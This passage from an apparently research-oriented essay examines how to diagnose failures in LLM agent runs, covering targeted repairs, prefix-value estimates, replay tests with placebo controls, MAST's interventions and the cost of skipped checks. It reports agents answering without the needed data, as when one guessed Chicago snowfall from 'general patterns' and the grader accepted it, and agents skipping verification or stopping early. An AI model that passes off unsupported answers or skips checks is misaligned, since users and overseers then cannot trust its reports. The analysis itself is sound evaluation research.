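| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 23 (4.29%) |
| Start again with a critic's advice | 3 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Redo a random step | 1 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Redo the last step | 1 | 7 (1.31%) |

The targeted repair did best on all three systems. Generic reflection and criticism did no better than an unguided restart, so any successes they had may have come from the extra attempts.

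The experiment can't show that the suspicious step caused the failure. The targeted repair differs from the random one in both the step it redoes and the advice it gives, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Giving the same specific advice at a random step would have helped separate them. The figures for full restarts may also be too low. The published counts record 1,021 model calls for roughly 1,500 unguided restarts, so either the count missed many calls or many restarts ended almost at once. The restart prompt also limited the system's output to a final answer and a short note about what evidence would be needed, which may have made it less likely to do the work.

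Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. An agent this unstable will sometimes turn a failure into a success no matter what the researchers edit. In one case the task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run lacked the weather data. An unguided restart also lacked it, and the system reported that it had based its answer of 30% on general historical patterns, but the grader accepted the answer.

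None of this gives a figure for skipped checks. The four symptoms come from MAST, but Luan and colleagues left out its three verification failure modes, including premature termination. One of their rules flags an answer given without any evidence from a tool when the task needs one, but they count these cases as a mismatch between plan and action.

### Measuring the chance of success at each step

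Shen and colleagues restart failed runs from intermediate steps, running many continuations from each step instead of one. Their *prefix value* *V*(*t*) is the share of continuations from step *t* that succeed. If an error at step *t* caused the agent to fail the task, *V* should drop between steps *t* − 1 and *t*.

One study estimated how the chance of success changed over 47 failed coding runs, using 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run. It then tested the steps that four judge models had labelled as the first mistake. The chance of success didn't fall at 64 of the 95 labelled steps, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only four. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

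The researchers then calculated what would happen if a controller restarted the agent at different points. Restarting where the curves showed better odds for a fresh start raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step a judge had labelled lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the judges also flagged runs that were going to succeed. In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell over several steps, so no single step was mainly responsible for the failure.

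This measure can understate the effect of a skipped check because *V* compares a step with what the same agent usually does from that point. Suppose the agent in the order run opens page 2 in only one run in ten. Its chance of success is about 0.1 before step 7 and zero after it, so stopping early lowers that chance by only 0.1, although opening the page would almost guarantee success. An agent that never opens page 2 would show no drop. A flat curve therefore shows only that the agent did nothing unusual at that step, and the missing check may still have caused the failure.

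Testing a habit requires making the agent do something it wouldn't have done, with a control. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a system called ReplayRCA that restores the same state twice, tries the changed action in one copy and repeats the original action in the other. The repeated action acts as a placebo. For the two faults in the order run, the test would look like this:

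1. Restore the shop's database and the log to the point just before step 6. In half the copies, cancel C as before. In the other half, look up C first and then cancel it. Let the agent continue.
2. Restore the state just before step 7. In half the copies, send the original reply. In the other half, open page 2 and let the agent continue.

Adding the lookup in the first test would probably change nothing, because order C hadn't shipped. In the second test, the agent would open page 2 and see order D, and most copies of the agent would presumably then cancel it. The skipped lookup and the early stop are both labeled correctly, but only the early stop caused the failure.

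Small effects take many runs to detect. Researchers need about 350 runs in each half to reliably tell a success rate of 40% from one of 30%. Restoring the state is also hard. Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 74% of the runs they tried, because the others printed values that changed each time. Luan and colleagues point out that replaying a recorded "success" doesn't repeat what the tool did. If a replay of the order run only returns the message that A is cancelled, A stays open in the database, and even a perfect repair would fail.

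Forcing a check also doesn't help when the agent acts against the check's result, as in the *HANDBOOK.md* failures mentioned earlier. In one, the agent re-checked who had approved an item and concluded that user U005 was the finance controller. U005 was a junior analyst, and the agent had already retrieved all the facts it needed to work that out.

Researchers can also run the test in reverse by removing a check from a run that would otherwise go well. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) does something similar with agents that search for evidence in several rounds. One of its interventions forces the agent to answer before its next search. The researchers keep the runs where the agent recovers as evidence of resilience, so they can see how often a missing search leads to a wrong answer. Removing a check tests whether skipping it is enough to cause a failure, while a repair tests whether making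 the check would have prevented one.

### MAST's interventions

Cemri and colleagues tested their diagnosis by changing two systems and measuring success again. One change was to rewrite the agents' prompts, and the other was to alter the topology, meaning which agents talk to each other and in what order. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Version | AG2 with GPT-4, maths | AG2 with GPT-4o, maths | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, HumanEval |
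| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 84.75 | 84.25 | 25.0 | 89.6 |
| New prompts | 89.75 | 89.00 | 34.4 | 90.3 |
| New topology | 85.50 | 88.83 | 40.6 | 91.5 |

The maths figures are averages over six runs on 200 problems. With GPT-4, the new prompt clearly helped, but the gain from the new topology was not significant (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, both gains were significant (p = 0.03). HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, left little room for improvement.

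ChatDev's apparently large gains come from solving 8, 11 and 13 programs out of 32, and Cemri and colleagues report no repeated runs. Even if the new topology solved the same eight programs as the original and five more, an exact paired test would give p = 0.06.

Each intervention also changed several things besides verification:

- AG2's new prompt asked the agent to verify its solution step by step in a separate section. It also reorganised the instructions and told the agent to return "None" when a problem lacks necessary data. Cemri and colleagues' own examples include an AG2 run on a problem that could not be solved for this reason, so the new rule may account for some of the gain.
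- AG2's new topology replaced two agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.
- ChatDev's new prompts told the tester to cover edge cases, but they also rewrote the other roles and let only senior agents end a discussion.
- ChatDev's new topology let the process loop until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that every review was satisfied, up to a limit. It added checking, but also more rounds of work.

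The paper's main text attributes the 9.4-point rise to better role descriptions alone and the 15.6-point rise to an added check of the overall objective, which is more specific than these designs allow. According to the appendix, the first change also strengthened the tester's instructions, and the second change was the loop. The results support the general claim that better design can improve a system without a better model, but they don't show how much of the gain came from verification.

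The number of labelled faults fell after both the prompt changes and the topology changes, and Cemri and colleagues conclude from these counts that the topology changes worked better on both systems. But AG2 solved at least as many problems with the new prompts as with the new topology under either model, and clearly more with GPT-4. A drop in labelled faults therefore can't replace measuring success.

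### Skipped checks that did no harm

The main argument for recording a skipped check that didn't cause a failure is that the agent succeeded by luck, which it can't rely on in other runs. Still, an annotator might reasonably leave it out. Suppose one order in 20 has already shipped when the customer asks to cancel it. An agent that never checks the shipping status will still be right 95% of the time, and it has a 36% chance of handling 20 cancellations without a mistake. It could easily pass a test that scores only outcomes.

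In a benchmark, the luck repeats on every run, which makes the problem worse. Order C is always unshipped in the test database, so the agent can skip the lookup a hundred times and pass every time. Rerunning the test won't expose the habit, but labeling the missed check will, and so will a second version of the task in which C has shipped.

The objection is that not every check is worth making. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a tool for testing business agents, gives the example of a product request that the agent should answer with one direct lookup. An agent that searches the catalogue first gives the right answer by the wrong path. According to the paper, the workflow's owner decides whether the extra search matters, and an annotator can't infer this from the answer. The same applies to a missing step.

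Enforcing checks also has drawbacks. *PolicyGuard* compares its program with an earlier one, ToolGuard, which made 7 to 10 extra lookups per run in the background. ToolGuard's error messages also led agents to retry blindly, so it lengthened runs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as PolicyGuard's checklist did.

As a simple rule, a check is worth making if the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the cost of the mistake, exceeds the cost of the check. If wrongly cancelling a shipped order costs the shop $30 and one order in 20 has shipped, skipping the lookup costs $1.50 on average, so a lookup that costs a cent is clearly worthwhile. A second lookup of A moments after step 3 isn't worth a cent if the chance that A shipped in between is one in 100,000, because it saves only 0.03 cents on average.

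Some violations in successful runs come from a badly written rule or an impossible task. In 26 of the 71 successful AgentDojo runs with a violation, the user had asked for the forbidden action. Counting those runs as careless would blame the agent for a conflict between the user's request and the policy.

This objection is stronger against enforcing checks than against recording them. A required-order rule can label every skipped lookup with almost no extra work, and the shop can decide later which ones matter. Suppose the annotator also records what a wrong guess would have cost. If agents skip the lookup in a fifth of cancellations, the shop can then estimate its expected loss, even if no customer has complained.
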